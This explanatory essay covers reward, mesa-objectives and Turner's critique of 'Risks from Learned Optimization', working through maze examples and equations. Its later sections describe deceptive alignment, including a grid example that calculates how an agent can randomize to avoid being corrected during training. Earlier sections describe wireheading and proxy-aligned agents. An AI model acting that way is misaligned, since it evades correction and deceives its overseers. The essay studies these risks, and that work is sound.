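# Base objective, mesa-objective and the claim that reward is not the policy's goal

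## Reward, policy and goal: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and chatbots this way. Safety researchers ask what, if anything, such a program is trying to bring about when it acts on its own after training. An obvious answer is that it is trying to get reward.

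The dispute over that answer centres on two texts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished the objective that a training process optimizes from the objective that the trained system may itself pursue. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning do not in general optimize reward. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that the basic point was already in it. Whether that is right depends on what one takes the basic point to be, which is hard to pin down because writers use "objective" for several different things. A toy maze is enough to distinguish them.

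### An agent in a maze

Suppose a program moves a marker through a maze drawn on a grid. At each step it receives an observation, such as a picture of the squares around the marker, and outputs a move. The policy is the function from observations to moves. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run through the maze, from the start until the marker reaches the exit or a time limit is reached.

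The designers attach a reward of 1 to reaching the exit and 0 to every other step. What the training process tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on rewards that come late:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward after the first move and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that gets out on its third move has a return of 0.81, and one that gets out on its ninth has a return of 0.43, even though the reward at the door is the same in both cases.

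Before training, the policy goes left or right at the first junction with equal probability. To keep the arithmetic small, let a single weight $\theta$ fix that choice, with the probability of left equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that $\theta = 0$ gives one half. The agent happens to go left and reaches the exit on its third move. Only now does the training algorithm touch the weight. One of the simplest rules, REINFORCE, makes this change:

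$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log \pi(\text{left})$$

Here $\pi(\text{left})$ is the probability of going left and $\alpha$ is the step size. The derivative gives the direction to move the weight to make the chosen action more likely, and at $\theta = 0$ it equals 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and $G = 0.81$, the weight rises from 0 to about 0.41, and the probability of going left rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the agent had gone right and run out of time with a return of zero, the weight would not have changed. After enough episodes, the policy turns left nearly every time.

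This rule multiplies the size of the change by the return. The policy's only input is the squares around the marker, so it does not receive the return. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) describes this as the standard arrangement, in which the training algorithm uses reward to improve the policy between actions and the policy chooses each action without using the reward. Designers can change this by including the reward in the policy's observation. When training ends and the designers freeze the weights, the agent can go on solving mazes with no reward in the system.

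The reward arrived on the third move, but the left turn two moves earlier contributed to it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions or computations a reward should strengthen or weaken. REINFORCE does this crudely, by strengthening every action in the episode in proportion to the return that followed. If the agent bumps into a wall and then finds the exit, bumping into the wall becomes more likely too. This mistake is corrected only on average over many episodes, because runs without the bump get higher returns. Other algorithms learn to estimate the expected return from each position and credit an action only with the difference it made. Inside the network, the derivative divides the credit further, since each weight changes according to how strongly it affects the probability of the chosen action.

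### Three things "the agent's objective" can mean

In the maze example, "the objective" might mean any of three things, and any two of them can differ. It might be what the designers want, which is a program that finds its way out of any maze. It might be what the training process scores, which is the return on the training mazes. Or it might be what the trained policy pursues when it acts.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common reason that rewards fail to match what designers want, which is that reward functions often mix the ends people care about with the means by which they expect to reach them. Suppose the designers believe that the way out of the maze leads through a certain corridor and add a bonus of 0.3 each time the agent enters it. An agent that enters the corridor on its first move and reaches the exit on its third has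 a return of 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. If nothing cuts the episode off, an agent that steps in and out of the corridor forever has a return of 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the policy with the highest return never leaves the maze.

Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, uses the familiar story of King Midas to explain reward misspecification. Midas states his preferences inaccurately when he asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and the genie optimizes what he stated. The story works as a warning about bad specifications, but it assumes that the genie adopts the specification as its aim. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a policy pursues something different from what it is scored on in training.

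Mikulik's essay illustrates that difference with a maze task in which every exit door happens to be red during training. The designers then freeze the policy and move the agent to new mazes where the exits are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. Mikulik imagines three outcomes: the agent may go to the blue doors as competently as before, it may twitch or walk into walls, or it may reliably and skilfully find the red object in every maze. In the second case the agent has lost its competence, so we learn little about its goal. In the third it is still competent, and if it makes sense to speak of a goal here at all, its goal is red objects. This agent received the same reward in training as the one that goes to blue doors, and it was the reward the designers meant to give, so the difference must lie in the policy.

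Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, made the same distinctions on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on risks from AI. He separated human goals, the loss function used to train a model, and the objective the model learns to follow. A loss function gives a number that training reduces, just as reinforcement learning increases return. Outer alignment is the problem of aligning the loss function with human goals, and inner alignment is the problem of aligning the model's own objective with the loss function. In the paper, the base objective is what training scores, and the mesa-objective is what a trained model may itself search for.

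A trained policy need not have a goal. A policy with the single rule "turn left at the first junction" gets a high return in a maze where that turn leads to the reward, and saying it has a goal adds nothing to this description.

### Who does the maximizing

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, describes reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", in a sentence that Turner quotes near the start of his essay. The sentence does not specify who or what maximizes the reward.

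It could be the algorithm. In the maze, REINFORCE changes the weights in a direction that, on average, raises expected return. Read this way the sentence describes what the procedure is for, and one can check it by looking at the update rule. (Even so, "maximize" names an aim. The procedure can stall at a policy that no small change improves.)

It could also be the trained policy, in which case the sentence implies that the network picks its moves for the sake of reward. That is a claim about what training produces, and the update rule alone does not establish it. Turner counts the textbook's authors among those who expect this of very capable policies.

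A later chapter of the same book, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, makes the two readings easy to confuse. It uses "agent" for "the learner and decision maker" together, and it describes rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time". In the maze, the learner is the update rule and the decision maker is the network. These are separate pieces of software, and the designers can switch off the update rule and keep the network. The distinction matters when the network faces situations that training did not cover. In a small problem, where the algorithm can try every move in every position many times, it makes little difference, because a successful algorithm ends with the highest-return move in every position and the policy behaves as a seeker of return would.

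One such situation that has had a good deal of attention is wireheading, in which an agent acts on the channel that delivers reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a terminal in a corner of the maze might be wired to the computer that records the reward, so that an agent there could enter a 1 without going near the exit. This differs from the corridor trick, where the designers' formula was bad but worked exactly as they wrote it, because the agent at the terminal interferes with how the formula works. If trained policies pursue reward, a policy that understands the terminal has a reason to use it. But if the textbook's sentence describes only the algorithm, we can't infer from it what the frozen policy will do there.

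### The texts and their dates

The paper by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant is dated 11 June 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, supported the work. In the same year, Mikulik turned a summer-school talk about the paper into "Utility ≠ Reward", an informal essay of about 3,300 words. He credits the core ideas equally to Skalse, van Merwijk, Hubinger and himself.

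*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), a longer report by the researcher Richard Ngo, sets out a general case for concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work. The report is dated 28 September 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the field, and its chapter on alignment is dated 1 October.

Turner's essay appeared on 25 July 2022, and he has since amended it twice. On 15 November 2022 he corrected its account of how reward acts on a network, and on 18 September 2023 he added a note limiting which algorithms the essay addresses. A comparison with the earlier texts therefore has to specify which version of the essay it uses.

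### Four claims

"Reward is not the agent's goal" can express at least four claims, and a text can make one of them without making the others.

The separation claim is that a trained policy's goal, if it has one, can differ from the reward it was trained on. A single agent that runs to red objects after being trained to reach maze exits would establish the claim. Accepting it does not require a view about how training works inside the network. It is enough to picture training as a search through many candidate policies that keeps whichever score well, since candidates with different goals may score equally well on the same mazes.

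The mechanism claim is that reward affects a policy only through the updates it causes, and that the effect of those updates depends on what the network already computes. Someone can hold the separation claim and reject this, for instance because they think long training produces much the same policy whatever the network computed at the start. Someone who accepts the mechanism claim can still think that a reward function states what is good, just as an examiner's marking scheme states which answers are right even though it reaches the pupil only through marks.

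The type claim contradicts that last thought. It holds that designers should read a reward function as a schedule of updates, not as a statement of which outcomes are good. The corridor bonus fits this reading, since a designer can add it without thinking that standing in corridors is valuable. Experiments bear on the type claim only indirectly, because it concerns how designers should understand reward functions. For the same reason, it doesn't predict which goals a policy will learn. One can accept the claim and still expect training on many unlike tasks to produce a policy whose goal is reward, since reward is what all the tasks have in common.

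The improbability claim is the forecast that policies trained by reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward above all else. If such policies have goals, this implies the separation claim, that a goal can differ from reward. The converse does not hold, because the separation claim would be true whether goals differed from reward in one trained policy out of a thousand or in nearly all of them. The improbability claim also allows for a policy that values reward a little but values other things more.

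## What the 2019 paper on learned optimization distinguished

Hubinger and colleagues begin by distinguishing a trained system's "purpose", which is what training optimized it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose, but many have no goal.

The 2019 paper uses a bottle cap as its example of something with a purpose but no goal. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but nothing in it compares ways of holding water and picks the best one. A person did that earlier, by looking through possible designs until one worked. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), and Filan shares the credit for it with Abram Demski. Filan has since described the view behind it as that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", and the 2019 paper takes much the same view. It treats image classifiers like bottle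 caps, because training has lowered their error rate but they don't usually search for anything when they label a photograph.

### Search as the test

The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside. For example, two programs might solve the same hundred mazes, one by storing a list of turns for each maze and the other by trying out routes on a map and taking the one that ends at the exit. Only the second is an optimizer, even though someone watching the two programs move through the mazes could not tell them apart.

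A learning algorithm also fits the definition, since it searches for settings of a network's weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens when that search finds a network that plans. Engineers had already built such networks deliberately. TreeQN, for example, is a reinforcement learning agent that looks ahead through a tree of possible futures to help estimate how good each action is. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive network might learn to do something similar without anyone building it in.

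When a learning algorithm produces a network that is itself an optimizer, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the algorithm the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer. The paper gives "mesa" as Greek for "below" and uses it as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and the paper warns against picturing it as a small agent that grows somewhere inside. The paper generally treats the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm with no plan to create an agent.

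Hubinger later said on AXRP that the paper defines optimization "in a very mechanistic way", and he mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative. For Dennett, a system counts as having a goal if treating it as though it had one helps us predict what it does. A tree that grows towards the light meets this test, whether or not anything in the tree performs a search.

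### Base, mesa and behavioral objectives

The base objective is the criterion the base optimizer uses to choose between systems, and the mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose between outputs. In the maze, the base objective ranks settings of the weights and the mesa-objective ranks routes. Programmers specify the base objective, either directly or by training a model to supply it, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever the search for a high-scoring network happened to find.

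"Risks from Learned Optimization" states that in reinforcement learning, "the base objective is generally the expected return". It adds that once training is finished, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective. A trained agent therefore chooses its actions without reference to the expected return that training was increasing.

This is a claim about direct dependence. Training still selected the weights for return, so "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that the agent's output will score well on it. The paper also predicts that in unfamiliar situations a mesa-optimizer will stick more reliably to its mesa-objective, because it computes its actions from that objective. Both points concern the agent after training, so they don't explain how reward changes the network during training.

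The paper's third objective, the behavioral objective, is what a system appears to be optimizing, judged from its behavior. The paper defines it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, where inverse reinforcement learning means looking for a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. This definition is less exact than it sounds. Behavior generally fails to pick out a single reward function, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of related work, and the word "perfect" doesn't determine which of the functions that fit to choose.

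Even a brick has a behavioral objective, since we can write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else. That function doesn't help us predict what the brick will do. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should be more informative, because the mesa-optimizer selects its outputs to pursue an objective.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the idea of an objective recovered from behaviour comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a research plan for training agents on a reward function that is itself learned from human feedback. The plan describes a "reward-result gap", the difference between the learned reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Leike and colleagues mostly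 attribute the gap to training that falls short, for instance when rewards are too sparse or the agent explores too little to find the best policy. They also mention agents that break down when their surroundings change or when an adversary tampers with their inputs.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent could earn the highest possible return in training and still have a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. Its behaviour may depart from the base objective later. They call closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem, "inner" because both objectives are internal to the machine learning system.

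The earlier plan also contains the claim that if we understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". The 2019 paper gives a reason to reject that inference. If we understand the reward function, we know what training optimized the agent to do, but we need a further argument to establish what the agent itself optimizes for.

### The pair of equations

The paper's third section opens by putting this relationship into symbols:

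$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, where the earlier maze example had just one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that a network with those weights carries out. $O_{\text{base}}$ and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ are the base objective and the mesa-objective, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average over the situations the agent may meet. "Arg max" means the choice that makes what follows it as large as possible, so $\theta^*$ is the set of weights that training ends up with.

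The second line describes a network with fixed weights $\theta$. If the network is a mesa-optimizer, those weights contain an objective, which is why $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is written as "given $\theta$". The network searches for the policy that does best by that objective, and the result is $\pi_\theta$. The first line describes training, which runs this policy on the training tasks and scores it with the base objective. In effect, training does this for every possible setting of the weights and keeps the one with the highest score.

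The mesa-objective doesn't appear in the first line. It can affect the score only by affecting the policy. Now suppose two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, contain different objectives but produce the same policy on the training tasks. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta_1})\big) = \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta_2})\big)$$

and the score gives training no reason to prefer one over the other. An employer who pays by results is in a similar position with respect to the motives of the staff. The authors in fact credit the equations to a then forthcoming work by van Merwijk on AI development as a principal-agent problem, which is the economist's term for delegating a task to someone who may have other aims.

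The equations simplify in at least two ways. The second line assumes that the network finds the best policy for its objective, as the authors say explicitly. A real network would plan imperfectly, so training would select for planning skill as well as for a useful objective. The first line picks the best of all possible settings, but REINFORCE and similar algorithms start from one setting and change it in small steps, so the result can depend on the starting point.

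Training can also select partly on what is inside the network, as it does when many designers add a penalty for large weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of selection very coarse. The size of the weights, for instance, is a poor guide to which objective they contain. To select for a particular mesa-objective, designers would first need to find it in the network, and Hubinger and colleagues considered the transparency methods of 2019 too limited for that.

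### Red doors and a delayed lamp

The 2019 paper also uses Mikulik's maze with the red exit doors, and it defines the two objectives that training cannot distinguish there. The base objective is 1 if the agent reached a door and 0 otherwise. The alternative, $O_{\text{alt}}$, is 1 if the agent reached something red and 0 otherwise. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, the two functions always agree during training and differ only in the new mazes.

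| What the agent reaches | $O_{\text{base}}$ | $O_{\text{alt}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, in training | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, in training | 0 | 0 |
| A blue door, in a new maze | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door, in a new maze | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one network has the mesa-objective $O_{\text{base}}$ and looks for doors, another has the mesa-objective $O_{\text{alt}}$ and looks for red things, and both always reach what they look for. Both score 1 on average in training, so they tie under the first equation. In the new mazes, the door-seeking network still scores 1 and the other scores 0. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the door-seeking network robustly aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective in both sets of mazes, and calls the other pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees only in the training mazes.

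More varied training would help. If a fraction $p$ of the training mazes have a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the door-seeker still averages 1, but the red-seeker averages $1 - p$. If one maze in twenty is like this, the red-seeker loses 0.05, which creates some training pressure towards the door-seeker. But someone has to think of varying the door colour, and there may be many other features that every training maze shares.

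The lamp example is stranger, because the reward itself carries information that could distinguish the two objectives. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that nothing else can turn it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. One agent's mesa-objective is to maximize lamp light, and another's is to press the button as many times as possible. Hubinger and colleagues point out that both agents will press the button as often as they can, so they behave identically and get the same scores.

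An engineer could work out from the record of rewards what the reward was for. High reward arrives ten seconds after each press, when the lamp comes on, so it must come from the lamp. In the red-door maze no such record would help, because "door" and "red" fit every entry equally well. Here the record is evidence for the lamp, but selection still cannot separate the agents, because the score depends on what an agent does and both do the same thing.

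One can take the paper's example slightly further. If the episode ends at a fixed time, a press in the last ten seconds will never light the lamp. The agent that values presses will keep pressing, while the agent that values light has no reason to. Their returns are still equal as long as pressing carries no penalty. Selection by return can therefore fail to separate agents that visibly behave differently, because it depends only on differences that change the score.

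Neither example shows which objective is likely to result from training when several would score equally well. The paper discusses this later, including why a network might acquire a stand-in for the base objective and how a network might hide its objective during training.

### Evolution and the earlier term "daemon"

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an example in which the two objectives seem to have diverged already. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives. Most organisms merely carry out heuristics that evolution has selected, and a plant isn't trying to achieve anything. But human brains run goal-directed searches of their own, and people don't generally value the frequency of their genes in the population. When they act on what they do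 value in a new way, such as by deciding not to have children, they may do badly by evolution's criterion. In the paper's terms, evolution is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers.

People obviously don't care only about fitness. If they did, according to *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay about where human motives come from, a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a net drain on the family's resources, and would then end her own life.

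Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer the comparison with evolution as an evocative picture and, "to some extent, an existence proof". That seems about right. If the description of humans is correct, a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. But this doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network will do the same, or how often it would. Evolution acts on DNA, which only indirectly determines the structure of a brain, whereas deep learning adjusts the weights themselves.

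The comparison with natural selection is older than the paper. *Optimization daemons*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what may happen when heavy optimization pressure turns a system into an optimizer. It calls the new optimizer a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection. According to the article, human goals at first correlated well with reproductive fitness but later stopped doing so reliably. *Mesa-Optimization*, an AI Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, dates the article to "probably" 2016 and traces a similar idea to a 2003 mailing-list message by Wei Dai.

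Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the word "daemon", which they considered potentially misleading. The word came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. In one of the article's examples, an artificial general intelligence heavily optimizes one of its internal systems, and a daemon emerges and takes over the whole intelligence, in pursuit of something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. This could mislead readers into picturing a creature loose inside a machine, whereas the mesa-optimizer of the 2019 paper is the trained network itself, when that network works by search.

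The idea that a system can pursue a goal other than the one it was selected for predates 2019. The paper added definitions that apply this idea to ordinary machine learning, where gradient descent does the selecting and the criterion may be expected return.

### Policies that do not search

The definitions don't apply to policies without an internal search. A policy trained in the red-door maze might learn only a reflex to turn towards any patch of red in view and go forward if the way is clear. In a new maze with simple corridors, it would head for red objects, much as the pseudo-aligned agent does. But it doesn't compare routes or represent an objective, so it has no mesa-objective and the second equation doesn't apply to it. Strictly speaking, it cannot be pseudo-aligned, and the inner alignment problem, which concerns mesa-optimizers, doesn't arise for it.

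"Risks from Learned Optimization" allows for such policies. It uses "learned algorithm" as the general term for whatever training produces, and says that there need not always be a mesa-objective. It also suggests that safety might be easier if designers could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Still, a designer who watched the reflex policy run past a blue door towards a red chair would probably say that something similar had gone wrong. The paper can describe this with the behavioral objective, but its account of inner alignment is about the mesa-objective.

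Studying search helps us understand why a system behaves as it does, and therefore when it may stop behaving that way. If we know that an agent reaches red objects by trying out routes on an internal map, we can predict that it will get lost when the map is wrong. We can't predict that only from its behaviour in familiar mazes.

In the same example, though, an agent that plans with a bad map may wander, and its mesa-objective will then be a poor guide to where it goes, while the reflex policy keeps heading for red. Whether a system searches internally therefore doesn't settle whether its goal predicts its behaviour in new situations. "Risks from Learned Optimization" concedes something similar in a footnote, saying that it assumes search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

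*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a response to the 2019 paper, argues that humans clearly fail the definition of a mesa-optimizer because most of their optimization is implicit. If so, the paper's most vivid example of a mesa-optimizer isn't one. People do sometimes compare plans and choose between them, which arguably counts as search in the relevant sense, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective function, and it is much less obvious that a human brain contains one. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper, says that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that this would make it hard to establish whether a given network is one.

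### The four claims

Hubinger and colleagues state the separation claim directly when they write that a mesa-optimizer might optimize for "something other than the specified reward function". Their definition limits the claim to policies that search, so extending it to the reflex policy requires a broader notion of having a goal.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" contains only part of the mechanism claim. Its remark that a finished agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective fits well with the idea that reward affects a policy only through updates. But the mechanism claim also says that an update's effect depends on what the network already computes, and the paper's two equations leave this out. They describe training as a choice among candidate networks, and the best candidate is the same regardless of the network's starting point.

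The type claim does not appear in the paper, and the paper's vocabulary fits poorly with it. Treating the difference between base objective and mesa-objective as a problem to be solved implies that the policy's goal should match the base objective. In the maze with the bonus for entering a corridor, an inner-aligned agent would value entering the corridor, and on the paper's account the designers' choice of base objective would be at fault. On the type claim, the designers may have used the bonus only to steer the agent's training, without intending the agent to value entering the corridor.

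Matching the base objective is also ambiguous. In the red-door example, the base objective is a fact about the maze, whether the agent reached a door. Elsewhere it is expected return, which a training setup calculates from the rewards it records. The two descriptions agree until the agent finds a terminal like the one in the earlier maze. An agent that values recorded reward has a reason to use the terminal, while one that values reaching doors does not. Either agent could count as robustly aligned, depending on the description of the base objective.

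The improbability claim is about an agent that values recorded reward, and this part of the paper doesn't predict how likely such an agent is. "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that mesa-optimization "opens up the possibility" of a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and its conclusion describes the work as "still only speculative". The paper doesn't estimate how often a mismatch will occur, and it allows for an agent whose mesa-objective is expected return.

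## How the 2019 paper explained which objective a system acquires

When several objectives earn the same score in training, something else about training must determine which one a network ends up with. One way to explain the result, which can be called selection reasoning, is to survey the networks that training might produce and ask which of them score well, are simple, or are numerous. Another, which can be called update reasoning, is to start from a half-trained network and work out how its weights will change next. *Reward is not the optimization target* contains an example of update reasoning, in which credit assignment finds the thoughts and decisions responsible for a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations.

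Turner later objected that the 2019 paper mostly reasons about what training selects for, rather than how updates build up what a network computes. The mechanism claim is about updates, so if he is right about the text, the paper at best implies it. Most of the evidence is in the paper's third and fourth sections, on inner alignment and deceptive alignment.

### Why training might favour a stand-in

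Suppose engineers score a cleaning robot on how clean it leaves the floor. One robot might value sweeping dusty floors. It scores well in training, but will scatter the dust and sweep it up again if it later gets the chance. Another might value having dust in its vacuum cleaner. The floor is the easiest source of dust in training, but afterward the robot may discover that it can vacuum the soil from a potted plant. Hubinger and colleagues call both robots proxy-aligned, because each pursues a proxy that rises with the base objective during training. They call the second case instrumental alignment, because that robot cleans the floor as a means of collecting dust, whereas the first leaves the floor clean as a side effect of sweeping.

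In another of the paper's examples, a robot has the objective of minimizing how much stuff exists. It cleans well because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, but only until it learns enough about the world to correct that belief.

Hubinger and colleagues first explain why training would produce one of these robots, and not one that values clean floors, by unidentifiability, meaning that many objectives fit the training data equally well. A mesa-optimizer with any of these objectives other than the base objective is pseudo-aligned, so they conclude that most mesa-optimizers that score well will be pseudo-aligned.

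That conclusion doesn't follow from counting alone. If every door in the training mazes is red, tall and fitted with a brass handle, three other objectives fit as well as "door". But training doesn't draw objectives at random, so it needn't find "door" one time in four. Hubinger said on AXRP that when models behave identically on the training data, the outcome depends on the training process's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to favour some networks over others with the same score.

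One of two further arguments in the paper about such tendencies is that a proxy saves computation. An agent that valued only the base objective would have to figure out, each time it acted, which things in its surroundings promote that objective. If training instead gives the agent an objective that already includes good proxies, the agent has more computation left for planning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, this child would have to realize that stubbing it slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which a child who dislikes pain doesn't need to work out.

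The argument holds only if the proxy has a fairly stable causal link to the base objective. It also complicates one possible safety measure, which is to penalize a network for long computations. The penalty might discourage the network from searching at all, but if the network searches anyway, the penalty favours proxies.

The other argument is about compression, since training tends to favour networks with a short description. There are more pseudo-aligned objectives than robustly aligned ones, so some of the pseudo-aligned ones are probably simpler than any that match the base objective. The pressure towards these simpler objectives is greatest when an agent's observations reveal little about the base objective. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so to value genetic fitness they would have needed an inborn model of it, whereas food and pain are directly related to what people sense. The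 paper notes that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in this respect.

These arguments compare finished networks and give reasons why one with a proxy would have an advantage, but they don't describe how any network develops during training.

### What gradual training can reach

The paper comes closer to doing that in its discussion of local search. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so training may never produce a high-scoring network if all similar networks score badly. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of finding a given network its reachability. Training can reach a mesa-optimizer only if the score rises at nearly every step along some path to it. They think this could be a serious obstacle, because much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves the score.

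*Risks from Learned Optimization* explains which objective a system acquires partly through "subprocess interdependence". Training adjusts each parameter to improve the score "*conditional* on the other parameters", so the benefit of a new piece of computation depends on the pieces already there. Pieces that depend on few others should therefore develop first.

The paper doesn't put numbers on this, but a small example shows the effect. Suppose that in 80 percent of the training mazes the exit is the only red thing, and in the rest the exit is blue and there is a red object elsewhere. Let $u$ measure how well the network has learned which moves lead to which objects, and let $v$ measure how well it has learned to tell doors from other objects. Both run from 0 to 1. If the network heads for red things until it learns better, its score is roughly

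$$S = 0.8u + 0.2uv$$

The gain from a small increase in $v$ is $0.2u$, which is zero at the start because an agent that can't get anywhere gains nothing from knowing which objects are doors. The gain from increasing $u$ is at least 0.8 from the beginning, so $u$ grows first and the agent becomes competent at seeking red things. Learning about doors starts to help only after that.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude in general terms that mesa-optimizers might start out proxy-aligned and become robustly aligned only later, if at all. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into parts.

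This passage is the closest in the third section to the mechanism claim, because in it the effect of further training depends on what the network already computes. But it describes training as small steps toward a higher score, whereas an account of credit assignment would trace which computations were active when a particular reward arrived.

The paper also sets aside the idea of a path when it discusses adversarial training, in which designers look for situations that expose a wrong objective. It proposes to "model reachability of an objective as simply its length in bits". Designers must then rule out every shorter objective, and there are about a thousand bit strings shorter than 10 bits and about a million shorter than 20. The calculation shows why complicated objectives are hard to instil, but this simplification again reduces reachability to simplicity, so the starting point of training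 no longer matters.

### Planners with a trained reward predictor

Engineers can train an objective directly instead of selecting it through its effects on behaviour. They can write a planning algorithm by hand and train a separate model to predict reward, and the planner then uses those predictions to compare plans. Hubinger and colleagues say that this avoids some sources of pseudo-alignment, because training penalizes a bad prediction even if it would have led to a good policy.

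In the delayed lamp example, selection by return couldn't separate the agent that valued button presses from the one that valued light. But a model that predicted reward at the moment of each press would make errors, and training would correct them. The red doors remain a problem if only doors are red in training. A model that predicts reward for anything red would then make no errors in training, and a planner using it would later run to a red chair. The paper therefore says that this design doesn't guarantee robust alignment.

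The 2019 paper allows for systems that pursue something close to their reward function because engineers built them to. The later *When is reward ever the optimization target* denies that such systems can be sharply separated from others. It argues that an algorithm without a built-in model of its environment may still learn something that optimizes reward, and that one with such a model may not. The outcome depends on details such as the environment, the amount of data and computation, and how far training has converged.

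That seems possible. But the paper's reason for trusting the hand-built design doesn't apply if a network develops its own reward predictor while training scores only its actions, because training would then correct the predictor only when its errors led to worse actions.

### Learning the objective without adopting it

Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that a mesa-optimizer trained enough in varied environments will eventually have to represent the base objective in full. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In internalization, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it robustly agrees with the base objective. In modelling, the base objective becomes part of the network's model of the world, while the network's own objective may remain different. The information for such a model could come from the network's inputs. For example, an agent that forecasts technology stocks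 might read about current AI and infer its own situation.

A network that models the base objective might also learn that low scores lead to changes in its weights. If its own objective covers what happens after those changes, it has a reason to score well now so that the objective survives. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. It is a form of instrumental alignment, like that of the robot that cleans in order to collect dust, except that the network scores well to avoid being modified.

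The paper's example is a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The base objective is to get to corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as it can. There are five episodes, and only the first two are training. If the agent makes a wrong move in training, the update replaces its objective with the base objective. The agent knows all of this.

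If the agent goes to B in the first episode, it reaches B once and then goes to A for the other four. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent with this objective therefore does best by behaving perfectly until training ends.

Hubinger and colleagues then suppose that the agent can't tell which episode it is in. It has to choose one probability $p$ of going to B and use it every time. From the rules above, the expected number of visits to B is

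$$E(p) = p + (1-p)p + 3p(1-p)^2$$

The first term covers going to B in the first episode, and the second covers going there for the first time in the second episode. In either case, the agent makes no more visits. The last term covers getting through training unchanged and then having three chances to go to B. The maximum is at $p = 5/9$, or about 0.56, where the agent expects 1.13 visits, compared with 1 if it always goes to B and 0 if it never does. The paper gives $p \approx 0.61$ without a derivation. This doesn't match the stated rules, but the expected number of visits at 0.61 is also about 1.13. With either value, the agent does best by randomizing. An agent can thus have an incentive to deceive even if it can't detect the end of training.

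### The conditions for deception

The paper lists three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment.

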